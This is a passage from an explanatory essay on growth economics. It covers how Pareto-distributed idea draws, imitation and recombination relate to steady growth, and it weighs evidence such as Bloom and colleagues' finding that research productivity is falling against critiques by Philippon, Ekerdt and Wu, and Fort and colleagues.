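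The 1997 article takes up the suggestion. According to *Innovation as a search process*, the chance that a draw exceeds any given productivity rises over time, at a rate that depends on the amount of research.

A simple case shows how much help of this kind the trends allow. Suppose that the lowest possible draw, which was fixed at 1, now rises in proportion to K^γ, where γ measures the strength of spillovers. Every other draw rises by the same percentage. The growth formula becomes

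growth rate of A = (1/α + γ) × growth rate of K

Spillovers of this form multiply the number of patents by 1 + αγ, but the number is still constant when K grows at a constant rate. They therefore preserve all three trends, but they also make the tail index harder to infer. If K grows at 4 percent, a tail index of 2 without spillovers and a tail index of 4 with γ = 0.25 both give 2 percent growth.

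Growth still depends on an expanding research force, exactly as in the example without spillovers.

Sustaining exponential growth with a constant number of researchers would require much stronger spillovers. *Innovation as a search process* works out a case in which the lowest possible draw is always a fixed fraction of the current best. Suppose the fraction is a half and α = 2. One draw in four then beats the current best, however high that best has risen, and the draws that beat it do so by an average of 100 percent. With one draw per good every ten years, expected growth is 2.5 percent a year indefinitely.

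According to the textbook draft, Kortum's own model has no long-run growth without population growth. Jones adds that in the setting of the 1997 article, no fixed search distribution produces exponential growth from a constant number of draws per year. The corresponding condition in the idea production function is β > 0.

U.S. data support the limit. Research staff tripled between 1957 and 1989, but patents did not. If the search distribution had kept pace with the frontier, the chance of success per draw would not have fallen, and patents would have tripled too.

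## 1999-2020: moving distributions, imitation and the origin of Pareto tails

Whether steady growth requires ever more researchers depends on how much new ideas improve as the frontier advances. In the simplest version of Kortum's model, they do not improve, because the search distribution never changes. Later economists let the distribution change, often by having people draw from the distribution of one another's productivity.

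### Draws that keep up with the frontier

In his textbook draft *Innovation as a search process*, Peter Howitt argues that the distribution researchers draw from changes as technology improves, because they learn to aim at things they would not have thought of before.

Let n be the number of draws a year for one good, A the productivity of the current best idea and X the lowest possible draw. A draw beats the current best with probability (X/A)^α, and the draws that succeed improve on it by 1/(α − 1) on average. So

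expected growth rate = n × (X/A)^α / (α − 1)

If X is fixed, this falls towards zero as A rises. Howitt instead assumes that X is always the same fraction χ of A. Then A cancels, leaving

expected growth rate = n × χ^α / (α − 1)

A constant number of researchers now produces constant growth, and ideas do not get harder to find. In the idea production function, the difficulty parameter β is zero instead of α.

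The formula also implies that doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, the prediction that counted against Romer's model. For growth to stay level while US research effort rose 23-fold, χ^α would have had to fall by a factor of 23. With α = 2, the lowest draw would have had to fall by a factor of almost five relative to the frontier.

Buera and Oberfield (2020), in *The Global Diffusion of Ideas*, let draws keep up only partly. In their model, a new idea combines an original component, z, with an insight from another producer, whose productivity is q:

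productivity of the new idea = z × q^δ

The exponent δ, which they call β, measures the strength of diffusion. With δ = 0, insights do not matter and the model reduces to a simple version of Kortum's. With δ = 0.5, an insight from a producer four times as productive makes the new idea twice as good. With δ = 1, the model comes close to pure imitation.

Suppose z has a Pareto tail with index α. When the frontier doubles, the standard a new idea has to beat doubles too, which divides its chance of success by 2^α. But the insights also come from producers who are twice as productive, which multiplies the chance by 2^(αδ). Together these give

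β = α × (1 − δ)

The rough US estimate of β = 3 therefore fits either a tail index of 3 with no diffusion or a tail index of 6 with δ = 0.5. For any δ below 1, β is positive, and growth fades if the number of researchers stops rising.

Buera and Oberfield use international trade to learn about δ. They assume that producers get insights from the foreign firms that sell in their country, so cheaper trade brings better ideas. They simulate productivity from 1962 to 2000 for several values of δ and find that trade explains more of the differences in productivity growth between countries when δ is intermediate than when it is close to 0 or 1. In their preferred version, trade explains more than twice as much of these differences as it would without diffusion, and the model accounts for over a third of productivity growth in China, South Korea and Taiwan. This is evidence for partial diffusion,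 but those countries were mostly catching up with technology that existed elsewhere, so it is little help in understanding how discoveries at the frontier depend on earlier ones.

For any δ below 1, the distribution of the best ideas across goods also converges to a Fréchet distribution. Eaton and Kortum had introduced this distribution to trade theory in 2002 as a tractable way to model many unequal countries.

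### Growth through imitation

Lucas and Moll (2014), in *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time*, remove original research. A constant population divides its time between producing and searching. A person who searches observes the productivity of a randomly chosen person and adopts it if it is higher than their own. The search distribution is therefore the distribution of productivity across the population, and it improves as people learn.

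In the simplest case, everyone meets others at a constant rate m. A person below some productivity level moves above it by meeting someone who is already there. If G is the share of people above the level, then

increase in G per year = m × G × (1 − G)

This is the equation for the spread of an infection. It implies that the ratio of people above any productivity level to people below it grows at rate m. With m at 4 percent a year, the ratio doubles about every 17 years.

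The median is the level at which this ratio equals 1. With a Pareto tail, the share of people above a high level z is at first proportional to z^(−α). Multiplying that share by some factor moves the median up by the factor to the power 1/α, so in the long run

growth rate of productivity = m/α

The table applies the equation to three starting distributions, with m at 4 percent and the initial median set to 1.

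| Years | Median: Pareto, α = 2 | Median: exponential | Median: evenly spread from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 1.96 |
| 200 | 38.6 | 11.5 | 2.00 |
| 300 | 285 | 17.3 | 2.00 |

With the Pareto start, growth settles at 2 percent a year. With the exponential start, growth is slightly faster in the first century but falls to 0.7 percent in the second and 0.4 percent in the third. In the last column nobody can ever exceed 2, because nobody did at the beginning. In *Innovation and Imitation*, Benhabib, Brunet and Hager (2020) describe the general result that if the initial distribution has an upper limit, imitators collapse towards the frontier and imitation stops. Robert Lucas had already shown in 2009 that growth from imitation alone requires a distribution without an upper limit, but the exponential column shows that this is not enough for steady percentage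 growth.

In Lucas and Moll's full model, people choose how much to search, and m in the growth formula becomes the average meeting rate. The least productive people search full-time because they give up little output, while the most productive work almost full-time. Lucas and Moll use α = 2, a value Lucas had found consistent with the spread of American earnings. The average person then needs to observe someone else's productivity only once every 25 years to produce 2 percent growth. People search less than would be best for the economy because they ignore the benefit to others who later learn from them.

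In Perla and Tonetti's *Equilibrium Imitation and Growth* (2014), firms either produce or pay a cost to search for a better technology. The least productive firms search, and each draws a new productivity from those of the producing firms. With a Pareto distribution and α = 2, about 2 percent of firms are within 1 percent of the lowest productivity. If those firms redraw from the rest, the distribution stays Pareto with the same α, and its minimum rises by 1 percent. When 4 percent of firms do this each year, the whole distribution rises by 2 percent a year, and the gain from searching grows in proportion to productivity. With a bounded distribution, the gap between the worst and best firms closes until the gain no longer covers the cost.

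### Where new ideas come from

Lucas and Moll assume that the initial distribution of knowledge has a Pareto tail, which, taken literally, means that all the knowledge anyone will ever use already exists at the start. They acknowledge that some readers will find this hard to accept, so they add a second source of knowledge, a fixed distribution of undiscovered ideas from which people occasionally draw.

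If neither this source nor the initial population has a Pareto tail, long-run growth is zero. If either has one, the growth rate is again m/α, with α taken from the thicker tail. Growth can therefore continue even if productivity in the initial population has an upper limit, as long as the outside source has a Pareto tail. If outside draws occur at all, their frequency does not affect the long-run growth rate, but it can affect the level of productivity. When the outside source has the thicker tail and α = 2, ten times as many outside draws eventually make everyone about 3.2 times as productive as they would otherwise be. Lucas and Moll conclude that diffusion rather than innovation drives growth in their model.

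That conclusion depends on treating the population as a continuum, in effect infinitely many people. However rare outside draws are, some people in a continuum immediately find ideas above any given level, and imitation only has to spread them. In a population of 100 million with α = 2, the best person starts out roughly 10,000 times as productive as the worst. With m at 4 percent, that person's knowledge would take about 460 years to reach half the population, and growth from imitation would then be nearly over. Outside draws would prolong growth, but a constant number of draws a year from a fixed Pareto distribution raises the best idea's productivity only as a power of time, as in Kortum's model. Imitation cannot raise anyone's productivity above that of the best idea, so growth would eventually fade unless the population grew.

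The same issue arises in Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, where novices acquire the skill of the expert they work for. Each active expert trains more than one novice, so the share of people above any high skill level multiplies from one generation to the next. With a Pareto tail,

growth factor per generation = (novices per active expert)^(1/α)

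With 1.7 novices per expert and α = 2, productivity rises by 30 percent per generation. In one extension, initial skills have an upper limit, but every expert also takes fresh draws from a fixed latent distribution. The formula still holds if that distribution has a Pareto tail, however many draws each expert takes. If the tail is thin, growth slows to zero. Ide also treats each generation as a continuum.

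Ide mainly worries that AI will automate the entry-level work through which novices learn. If automation left each expert with 1.4 novices instead of 1.7, growth per generation would fall from 30 to 18 percent. Growth could instead rise if automation let the best experts supervise so much more work that they took on more novices.

In *Eventually, Noise and Imitation Implies Balanced Growth* (Luttmer 2012), firms imitate one another, and each firm's productivity also changes at random by small percentages. The initial distribution does not need a Pareto tail. Even if it has an upper limit, the economy converges to steady growth and productivity develops an approximately Pareto tail. Lucas and Moll give the growth rate in a simple case as σ × √(2m), where σ is the size of the random changes and m is the rate of imitation. With σ at 7 percent and m at 4 percent a year, growth is about 2 percent.

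In Luttmer's model, random changes alone would spread firms ever further apart. Imitation raises the laggards toward the lucky firms, while the lucky firms make further random gains from a higher level. Each gain is a percentage of what the firm has already achieved, so new ideas scale with existing ones, as in Howitt's variant. The model thus explains the Pareto tail but assumes that a given percentage improvement never becomes harder to achieve.

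### Production functions from Pareto draws

The 2004 paper by Jones that compared incomes with heights, published in 2005, also derives two familiar features of growth theory from Pareto draws. Economists usually describe output with the Cobb-Douglas production function:

output = constant × capital^s × labour^(1−s)

A 1 percent increase in capital raises output by s percent, however much capital there already is. Individual techniques are rarely so flexible, and a second excavator, for example, is of little use to a firm with one driver.

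In Jones's model, each idea is a technique with two numbers, a for output per worker and b for output per unit of capital. Each technique uses workers and capital in a fixed proportion, so output is the smaller of a × labour and b × capital. Researchers draw a and b independently from Pareto distributions with tail indices α_a and α_b.

To produce more than y, a technique needs a above y/labour and b above y/capital. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a quantity proportional to

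labour^(α_a) × capital^(α_b) × y^(−(α_a + α_b))

The output of a random technique therefore has a Pareto tail too, with index α_a + α_b. The economy uses the best of its K techniques, so

average output ∝ (K × labour^(α_a) × capital^(α_b))^(1/(α_a + α_b))

This is a Cobb-Douglas function in which s equals α_b/(α_a + α_b). With α_a = 5 and α_b = 2.5, s is one third, close to capital's actual share of income. Firms cannot replace workers with machines within a single technique, but they can switch to a technique that uses more machines. Jones then ran 1,000 simulations with about 500 ideas in each, allowing some substitution within techniques, and estimated s at 0.325.

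Hendrik Houthakker derived a Cobb-Douglas production function from Pareto distributions in 1955. In his model, many firms have fixed techniques and limited capacity, and the economy expands by bringing in less productive firms. Doubling capital and labour therefore less than doubles output. Jones lets a firm use its best idea for everything it produces, so doubling both inputs doubles output.

The model also implies that technical progress is labour-augmenting in the long run, meaning that it has the same effect on output as adding workers. People accumulate capital about as fast as output rises, so output per unit of capital has no trend, while output per worker keeps rising. The techniques in use therefore have ever higher values of a but a stable average b, even though researchers also keep finding higher values of b. Output per worker grows at the growth rate of K divided by α_a. For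 example, if K grows by 10 percent a year and α_a is 5, output per worker grows by 2 percent a year.

Steady growth in the standard growth model requires either a Cobb-Douglas production function or labour-augmenting progress, and economists had often assumed one of them. Jones derives both from Pareto-distributed idea draws, the assumption that Kortum needed for steady growth. These results are not strong evidence for Pareto draws, however, because Jones chose the ratio of the tail indices to match capital's share and assumed that draws of a and b are independent.

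A moving search distribution can also disturb these results. Jones notes that the lowest possible a could rise exponentially without causing a problem, but a similar rise in the lowest possible b would push capital's share of income towards zero.

### The circularity objection

Kortum showed that Pareto draws produce exponential growth. In 1999, Xavier Gabaix showed that exponential growth can also produce a Pareto distribution, using a model of city sizes. Cities in the model grow at a common rate plus random shocks and cannot shrink below a minimum size, so their sizes settle into a Pareto distribution. Without the minimum, the same shocks would give a lognormal distribution.

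A simpler example has no luck in growth at all. Suppose that the same number of firms open every year, all at size 1. Each survivor grows by 4 percent a year, and 4.4 percent of firms close each year. A firm is larger than x only if it has survived for ln(x)/0.04 years, and the chance of that is

e^(−0.044 × ln(x)/0.04) = x^(−1.1)

Firm sizes therefore follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.1, even though nothing is drawn from one. In 2007 Luttmer built a full growth model in which random growth, entry and exit produce the Pareto tail in firm sizes.

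We should therefore expect Pareto tails among firms or cities in a growing economy, whatever distribution ideas come from. It would be circular to treat those tails as evidence that ideas are Pareto draws and then use the draws to explain growth. Jones called Pareto distributions and exponential growth "two sides of the same coin", and later showed that growth can be steady without a Pareto search distribution.

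The objection also affects the choice of α. Lucas and Moll take their value of 2 from the spread of earnings, and they note that economists who study firm sizes use a value of about 1. At the same meeting rate, a value of 1 gives twice as much growth as a value of 2. If growth itself created the Pareto tails in earnings and firm sizes, neither value describes a stock of undiscovered ideas.

Chen (2026), in *Economic Growth and the Rise of Large Firms*, offers evidence that the tail of the firm size distribution thickens as economies grow. In 33 countries between 2008 and 2017, the tail index fell as income per person rose, and in the United States it has fallen steadily for four decades. Chen explains this with a model in which firms learn only from firms more productive than themselves. Even the largest firms keep improving, and the tail thickens towards an index of 1. In Lucas and Moll's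 model, by contrast, the index of the productivity tail never changes. Chen measures firm size by employment, which can change for reasons unrelated to productivity, but the trend makes it harder to treat the size distribution as a copy of a fixed search distribution.

Patent data come closer to measuring ideas, but a patent's value depends on the size of its market as well as on the improvement it protects. A Pareto tail in market sizes can therefore produce one in patent values, even when the improvements have a thin tail.

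## 2017-2025: evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

Economists can also estimate a tail index from research effort and productivity growth, instead of from data on firm sizes, earnings or patent values. If progress comes from Pareto draws, the index determines how much extra research each doubling of productivity takes. Bloom and colleagues measured research and progress for the American economy and for particular products in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (circulated in 2017, published in 2020).

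### Chips, crops, drugs and companies

Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity in the whole economy fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s, because research effort rose 23-fold while growth fell by almost half.

Research productivity can fall for the economy as a whole even if no particular product has become harder to improve. In some growth models, the number of products rises along with the number of researchers, so each product gets as much research as before and improves just as fast. Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied single products, where growth in the number of products can't explain a decline.

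The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a regularity known as Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues added up the research spending of more than 35 multinational companies, using the share of each company's patents that concern semiconductors to decide how much of its spending to count (*Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, 2019). They found that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

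Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb measure progress in corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat by the average yield per acre on American farms, which roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. One version of their measure of research effort counts only research on better seeds, and another adds research on crop protection.

For medicine, Bloom et al. (2020) count the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year. Approvals showed little trend for decades, while research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014. Research productivity fell by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered, leaving an overall decline by a factor of 5. They also compare falling death rates with the number of medical publications. The years of life saved per 100,000 people associated with each published clinical trial on cancer fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006.

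For companies listed on the stock market, they compare research spending with the growth of sales, employment, market value and sales per worker.

| Measure of progress | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Halving time | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 14 years | 3.1 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 years | 0.2 |
| TFP, semiconductor industry | 1975–2011 | −5.6% | 12 years | 0.4 |
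| TFP, US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −3.7% | 19 years | 2.2 |
| Corn yield, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7 years | 7.2 |
| Corn yield, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 11 years | 4.5 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 years | – |
| Sales of listed companies | three decades | −11.1% | 6 years | 1.1 |
| Sales per worker of listed companies | three decades | −4.5% | 15 years | 1.1 |

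Bloom and colleagues calculate β by dividing the annual fall in research productivity by the annual growth of what researchers are improving. For the US economy, 5.1 percent divided by about 1.65 percent gives a β of about 3.1. Drugs have no β because approvals are a count of ideas, not a level of productivity.

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, yet β is far lower for chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 22 times while research productivity for chips halved four times. In the economy as a whole, TFP doubled twice while research productivity halved six times.

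The crop estimates are much less secure than the one for chips, because each is based on roughly one doubling of yields. They also depend heavily on which research one counts. Including crop protection research reduces β for corn from 7.2 to 4.5, and for cotton from 2.5 to about −1, which would mean that cotton was getting easier to improve.

### From β to a tail index

In Kortum's model with a fixed Pareto distribution, the frontier A is proportional to K^(1/α) and grows at 1/α times the growth rate of the research stock K. If researchers take R draws a year, K grows at the rate R/K. Leaving out constants, K equals A^α, so

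growth rate of A = (1/α) × R × A^(−α)

This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = α. If ideas are Pareto-distributed draws, Bloom and colleagues' estimates of β are also estimates of the tail index α.

Dividing the growth rate by R gives a research productivity of 1/(αK), which halves whenever the research stock doubles, whatever the tail index α is. A fast decline in research productivity therefore isn't evidence of a thin tail. The tail index instead affects how much A rises while research productivity halves, which is a third of a doubling if α is 3 and five doublings if α is 0.2.

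The conversion assumes that λ is 1. If researchers duplicate one another's draws, λ is below 1, the research stock grows more slowly than research effort, and the tail index is lower than the published β. With λ = 0.5, the figures for the US economy give an index of roughly 1.5 instead of 3.

The estimate of α also depends on the method of calculation. In steady growth, α equals the growth rate of K divided by the growth rate of A. If K grew as fast as research effort, at 4.3 percent a year, α is 2.6 for the US economy. The two methods give different results because TFP growth slowed down.

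### Are these tail indices believable?

With an index of 3, the average improvement is 50 percent. With K growing at 4.3 percent a year, each good would get a new best idea about every 23 years, which is possible as an average over many kinds of goods. An index of 3 is close to the 2.8 that Kortum obtained from TFP growth in private business. It is above most estimates for patent values and far below the indexes that fit actual spending on research.

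An index of 0.2 for chips is not believable if it describes single ideas. Half of all new best ideas would improve on the previous best by a factor of at least 32, and a quarter by a factor of at least 1,000. Because research effort grew by just under 7 percent a year, the chip industry would have found a new best idea only about once every 15 years. But chips improved steadily, by a factor of about two every two years.

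The mismatch disappears if the number of transistors on a chip depends on many factors that researchers improve separately. Suppose it is proportional to the product of 20 factors, such as the precision of the lenses and the purity of the silicon, and that ideas for each factor have a tail index of 4. If K grows by 7 percent a year for each factor, each factor improves by 7/4 = 1.75 percent a year. The number of transistors then grows by about 35 percent a year, as Moore's law requires. Researchers would find about 1.4 new best ideas a year across all 20 factors, and the median one would raise the number of transistors by 19 percent.

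Dividing the 7 percent growth of K by the 35 percent growth in transistors still gives 0.2, so an estimate of β for a whole product can be far below the tail index of the ideas that go into it.

### The tail index depends on the unit

Even for single ideas, the index depends on what one measures. Suppose draws have tail index α when productivity is measured as A, and someone else measures progress as B = A^s. B exceeds x exactly when A exceeds x^(1/s), so

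chance that B exceeds x = (x^(1/s))^(−α) = x^(−α/s)

The draws still have a Pareto tail, but its index is now α/s. B grows s times as fast as A in percentage terms, so β also becomes β/s. The returns to research effort, r, become s times as large. The same arithmetic applies to estimates of r for AI software.

Halving the width of the lines on a chip, for example, makes room for four times as many transistors. If ideas have a tail index of 0.4 when progress means narrower lines, the same ideas have an index of 0.2 when it means more transistors.

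Bloom and colleagues' own estimates for semiconductors show a similar gap. TFP in the industry grew by about 15 percent a year, less than half as fast as the number of transistors, and β is about twice as high when progress is measured by TFP. The two estimates use somewhat different data, but most of the difference comes from the measure of progress.

Transistor counts and economic value therefore need not have the same tail index. If doubling the number of transistors made a chip about 5 percent more valuable, an index of 0.2 for transistors would become 3 for value. Comparing the two values of β cannot show that chips are a richer field for research than the rest of the economy without knowing how much a transistor is worth.

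The choice of unit doesn't affect living standards, as long as the conversion is consistent. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones writes output as A^σ times labour, where σ measures how strongly ideas affect output. If a new unit doubles β, it also doubles σ, so output per person grows at the same rate.

But differences in units can't explain all the variation in β. The crop estimates all use yield per acre and still range from about −1 to 7.2, and a fixed Pareto distribution cannot produce a negative β.

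### Does productivity grow in a straight line?

The calculation of β assumes that percentage growth is the right measure of progress. Philippon (2022) disputes this in *Additive Growth*. He finds that TFP rises by about the same absolute amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls as its level rises. In an NYU Stern summary, Philippon says that American TFP has grown linearly for 90 years and that the additive model beats the exponential one in every country with TFP data.

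If the research stock K grows exponentially, draws from an exponential distribution produce a frontier that rises linearly, as in Evenson and Kislev's example. There would then be no constant tail index to estimate, because each time TFP doubled, its percentage growth rate would halve and the α calculated from that rate would double. Philippon's finding, if correct, would therefore imply a thin tail instead of a Pareto tail, unless growth in K slowed enough to account for the linear rise.

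Bloom and colleagues' data fall between the predictions of the additive and exponential growth models. By their figures, TFP more than tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, while its growth rate fell by almost half. Under additive growth, the rate should have fallen to less than a third of its earlier level, and under exponential growth it should have stayed constant.

A plain exponential distribution also doesn't easily fit the size of the increase. A 23-fold rise in K adds only about three times the value of an average draw to the frontier. This would triple TFP only if researchers had taken just one or two draws per good by the 1930s. A distribution with a tail between the exponential and the Pareto, such as a lognormal with a wide spread, fits more easily.

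Using British data from 1600 to 1914 and American data since 1890, Philippon finds that the size of the annual increase changed in the late 1600s, in the early 1800s and around 1930. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can look much like an exponential curve over several centuries. Such a pattern would also be consistent with Evenson and Kislev's idea that science occasionally opens up a new distribution to search.

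In *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth*, an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argues that the linear model fits better more because of its assumptions about random errors than because of the shape of growth. For instance, an exponential model can fit a long slowdown if its growth rate is allowed to drift, but not if the rate is fixed.

Callum Jones, Lopez-Salido and Philippon (2026) have since tested the additive model in *Is Growth Additive?* by giving it a low initial probability and updating that probability with American data. The data still favour the model. They report that professional forecasts and TFP in other countries fit it too. This makes the finding harder to dismiss as a quirk of the original regressions, at least for the period with good data.

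Even when TFP grows linearly, output per worker can accelerate because people invest part of what they gain. In a standard growth model in which capital receives a third of income, output per worker eventually grows in proportion to TFP to the power 1.5. Philippon therefore predicts ever larger absolute gains in living standards. If TFP instead grew exponentially, any power of it would too, so output per worker would also grow exponentially.

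Research productivity would still have fallen if TFP growth were additive. If 23 times as many researchers add the same amount to TFP each year, each adds a 23rd as much as before.

### Less able researchers

When the number of researchers grows faster than the workforce, the new recruits may be less good at research. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that this explains a substantial part of the fall in research productivity. They build a model in which workers choose between research and other jobs, fit it to earnings data, and conclude that the average ability of researchers has fallen substantially.

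Ekerdt and Wu find signs of the change when they compare the scores of two groups of Americans, surveyed from 1979 and from 1997, on a test designed for military recruits. Scientists and engineers in the later group had lower and more widely spread scores than those in the earlier group, while other workers' scores showed no such shift.

Ekerdt and Wu find similar evidence in patents. They compare inventors in the first ten years of their careers, grouped by the decade of their first patent. After controlling for the year, the technology and the number of co-inventors, the 2010s group's patents received about 42 percent fewer citations per inventor than the 1980s group's. They caution that they cannot fully separate ability from experience, and that experience might count for less now that people have more to learn before they can invent anything.

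This criticism does not change the link between β and the tail index, but it lowers the estimate of β. If researchers' average ability falls by 1 percent a year, effective research effort and the research stock both grow by 3.3 percent a year instead of 4.3 percent.

Bloom and colleagues made almost the same adjustment. Their measure of research effort depends on the wages of college graduates, who may have become less talented on average as more people went to college. When they assume that the wage of an equally talented graduate rose by an extra 1 percent a year, β falls from 3.1 to 2.5 for the economy but remains 0.2 for Moore's law. Using GDP per person instead of the wage gives similar results.

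Lower average ability could explain the whole decline only if it made the average researcher of the 2000s 41 times less productive than one of the 1930s. That is hard to believe, especially because a measure based on spending already gives less weight to researchers who earn less.

The criticism matters more for forecasts. Ekerdt and Wu show that selection does not change long-run growth in their model, because research cannot take a growing share of the workforce forever. A forecaster who mistakes a temporary fall in average researcher ability for a permanent increase in the difficulty of finding ideas will be too pessimistic. If research effort grows by 1 percent a year, productivity grows by 0.4 percent a year with a β of 2.5, but by only 0.32 percent with a β of 3.1.

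### More patents per dollar

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) argues against inferring the supply of ideas from economic growth, because regulation, competition and much else also affect growth. If growth is lower than expected, one can always choose a β that fits, but that doesn't show that a larger stock of knowledge caused the shortfall.

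One study matched American patents to almost all private employers in the United States, using confidential census data from 1977 to 2021. Research spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, much as Bloom and colleagues had found. But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose.

Among publicly listed companies, patents per dollar of R&D fell, as in the older studies that inspired Kortum. Fort and colleagues argue that these companies have become less representative. Their share of domestic patents fell from 63 percent at the start of the period to 55 percent at the end. Manufacturers' share of patenting also fell, from more than half to less than a third.

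Because patents might simply have become easier to get, Fort and colleagues also count both citations from other firms and the number of "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Both measures rose relative to research spending, even among listed companies.

They then estimate how much a firm's patenting rises when it does more research. In the late 1970s, a 10 percent increase in research spending was associated with 2.6 percent more patents, and by the 2010s with 4.8 percent more. This is good evidence that research at individual firms still produces results. It is weaker evidence about β, because it compares firms that face the same stock of knowledge at the same time. The estimate corresponds more closely to λ in the idea production function.

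Their test of whether the average firm patents less over time, for a given amount of research, is more relevant to β. They run it in 18 versions, with different measures of patents and research, and find a statistically significant long-term decline in only two. One of the two is the most traditional version, which compares the number of patents granted with research spending.

Rising patents per dollar are still compatible with falling research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it. They measure the percentage a researcher adds to productivity, while Fort and colleagues count new patents. Suppose TFP grows like the fourth root of the total number of patents. By the rule for changing units, a β of 3 for TFP becomes 0.75 for patents. Each time that total doubles, a researcher then produces 19 percent more patents a year, but the percentage those patents add to the total falls by 41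 percent.

The finding is harder to reconcile with Kortum's model. In that model, the chance that a draw earns a patent falls as 1/K whatever the search distribution, so no choice of α can make patents per draw rise. Patents per draw could still have risen if the number of goods had grown faster than the number of draws, but K and productivity would then have fallen. Therefore, if patents measure new best ideas consistently, Fort and colleagues' results contradict the link between β and the tail index rather than implying a different value for the index.

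That is a strong condition. Firms may now patent inventions they would once have kept secret, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas may matter more for growth and may be getting scarcer.

They also ask whether patents still lead to growth. When a firm's total number of patents grew 10 percentage points faster between 1977 and 1982, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster. Between 2012 and 2017, the figure was 3.7 points. They estimate that growth in patents accounts for about 27 percent of patenting firms' sales growth over the four decades. The slowdown after 2002 comes from slower employment growth and from factors common to all firms.

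However, those common factors include whatever firms learn from one another. If each firm's ideas now help other firms less, the estimates would show strong returns to a firm's own patents and a decline in everything else. Fort and colleagues mention this possibility, which would be another way for ideas to become less productive for the economy as a whole.

### What else could reduce research productivity

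One possible cause is the time researchers need to learn what is already known. If that time grows, each researcher takes fewer draws in a career. Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that the age at which inventors made their first invention was rising and that they were working in larger teams. Fort and colleagues cite this as evidence that innovation gets harder as a field matures.

Suppose the time needed for each draw rises as A^b. The number of draws a year is then R × A^(−b), and the growth formula gives

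β = α + b

With b = 1, a β of 3 implies a tail index of 2. Learning from better ideas has the opposite effect, making the tail index higher than β in Buera and Oberfield's model. Knowing β is not enough to tell which effect is present.

Some research may not be aimed at new ideas. Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025), in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, argue that established companies hire researchers partly to keep them away from potential rivals. The rivals then struggle to find researchers because the supply responds little to pay. They report that industries where established companies spend more on research have slower TFP growth and fewer displaced incumbents.

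If defensive hiring has grown, research spending has grown faster than the number of draws, and the true tail index is below the estimated β. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues consider this compatible with the view that ideas are getting harder to find, since in their model defensive hiring does more damage as discoveries get harder.

Drug research may also be wasteful because companies increasingly repeat one another's failed experiments, a possibility that Bloom and colleagues credit to Ufuk Akcigit and Qingmin Liu. A repeated failure costs as much as a new draw but adds nothing to the research stock. If so, publishing failures would raise research productivity even if the search distribution never changed.

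## 2021-2023: steady growth without a Pareto tail

Kortum's model requires a Pareto tail and does not easily explain why patents per dollar of research have risen. Jones addressed both problems in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, a 2021 working paper published in a journal in 2023. If new ideas are combinations of existing ones, the number of draws can grow much faster than the number of researchers. Growth can then be steady even if the search distribution has a thin tail.

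### Ideas as combinations

Gutenberg's printing press, one of Jones's examples, combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. Romer, in *Economic Growth*, uses the periodic table to show how many combinations remain untried. By Romer's count, mixing four of about a hundred elements in whole-number proportions up to 10 gives 330 billion recipes. Laboratories testing 1,000 a day would need nearly a million years to try them all. The count includes each mixture 24 times, once for each order of listing its elements, but testing the 13.5 billion distinct mixtures would still take 37,000 years.

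In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) built a growth model in which researchers pair existing ideas, much as plant breeders cross varieties. Each successful pair becomes a new idea that researchers can combine with others. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example that starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1 percent of pairs are useful. The first 100 ideas form 4,950 pairs, which yield 49 new ideas. The 149 ideas then form 6,076 new pairs, which yield another 61. Four rounds later there are 153 million untried pairs, up from 1.6 million one round earlier.

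Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) explain the Industrial Revolution in this way. They argue that people have combined and modified goods by the same process for at least 200,000 years, and that this process was certain to produce a long period of slow change followed by an explosion.

Growth over the past century has been steady, however. Weitzman's explanation is that testing combinations takes resources. If each test cost $1 million, the entire US GDP of 2020 would pay for 21 million tests, enough to test 1.6 million pairs but not 153 million. Once there are more combinations than people can afford to test, growth depends on how many they can afford. Weitzman concluded that our ability to process potential ideas limits growth more than our ability to generate them.

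Jones found it puzzling that the number of combinations then has essentially no effect on the growth rate. The example also treats all useful ideas alike, so a light bulb counts as one more source of light rather than an improvement on the candle.

Jones therefore combines Weitzman's idea with Kortum's, making each combination a draw from a search distribution. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N recipes. With 266 ingredients, there are about as many recipes as atoms in the observable universe. Jones uses the term "combinatorial growth" for the case where the research stock K equals 2^N and N grows at a constant percentage rate. Daron Acemoglu and Pablo Azar had also used 2^N combinations in a 2020 model, but they added only one ingredient per period. K then only doubled each period, so they still needed a Pareto tail.

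### The chance of beating the current best

Jones's main theorem applies to any continuous search distribution. Let G(x) be the chance that a draw exceeds x, and let A be the best of K independent draws. G(A) is then the chance that the next draw beats the current best. As K becomes large,

chance that K × G(A) is at least m → e^(−m)

In other words, K × G(A) settles down to an exponential random variable with a mean of 1.

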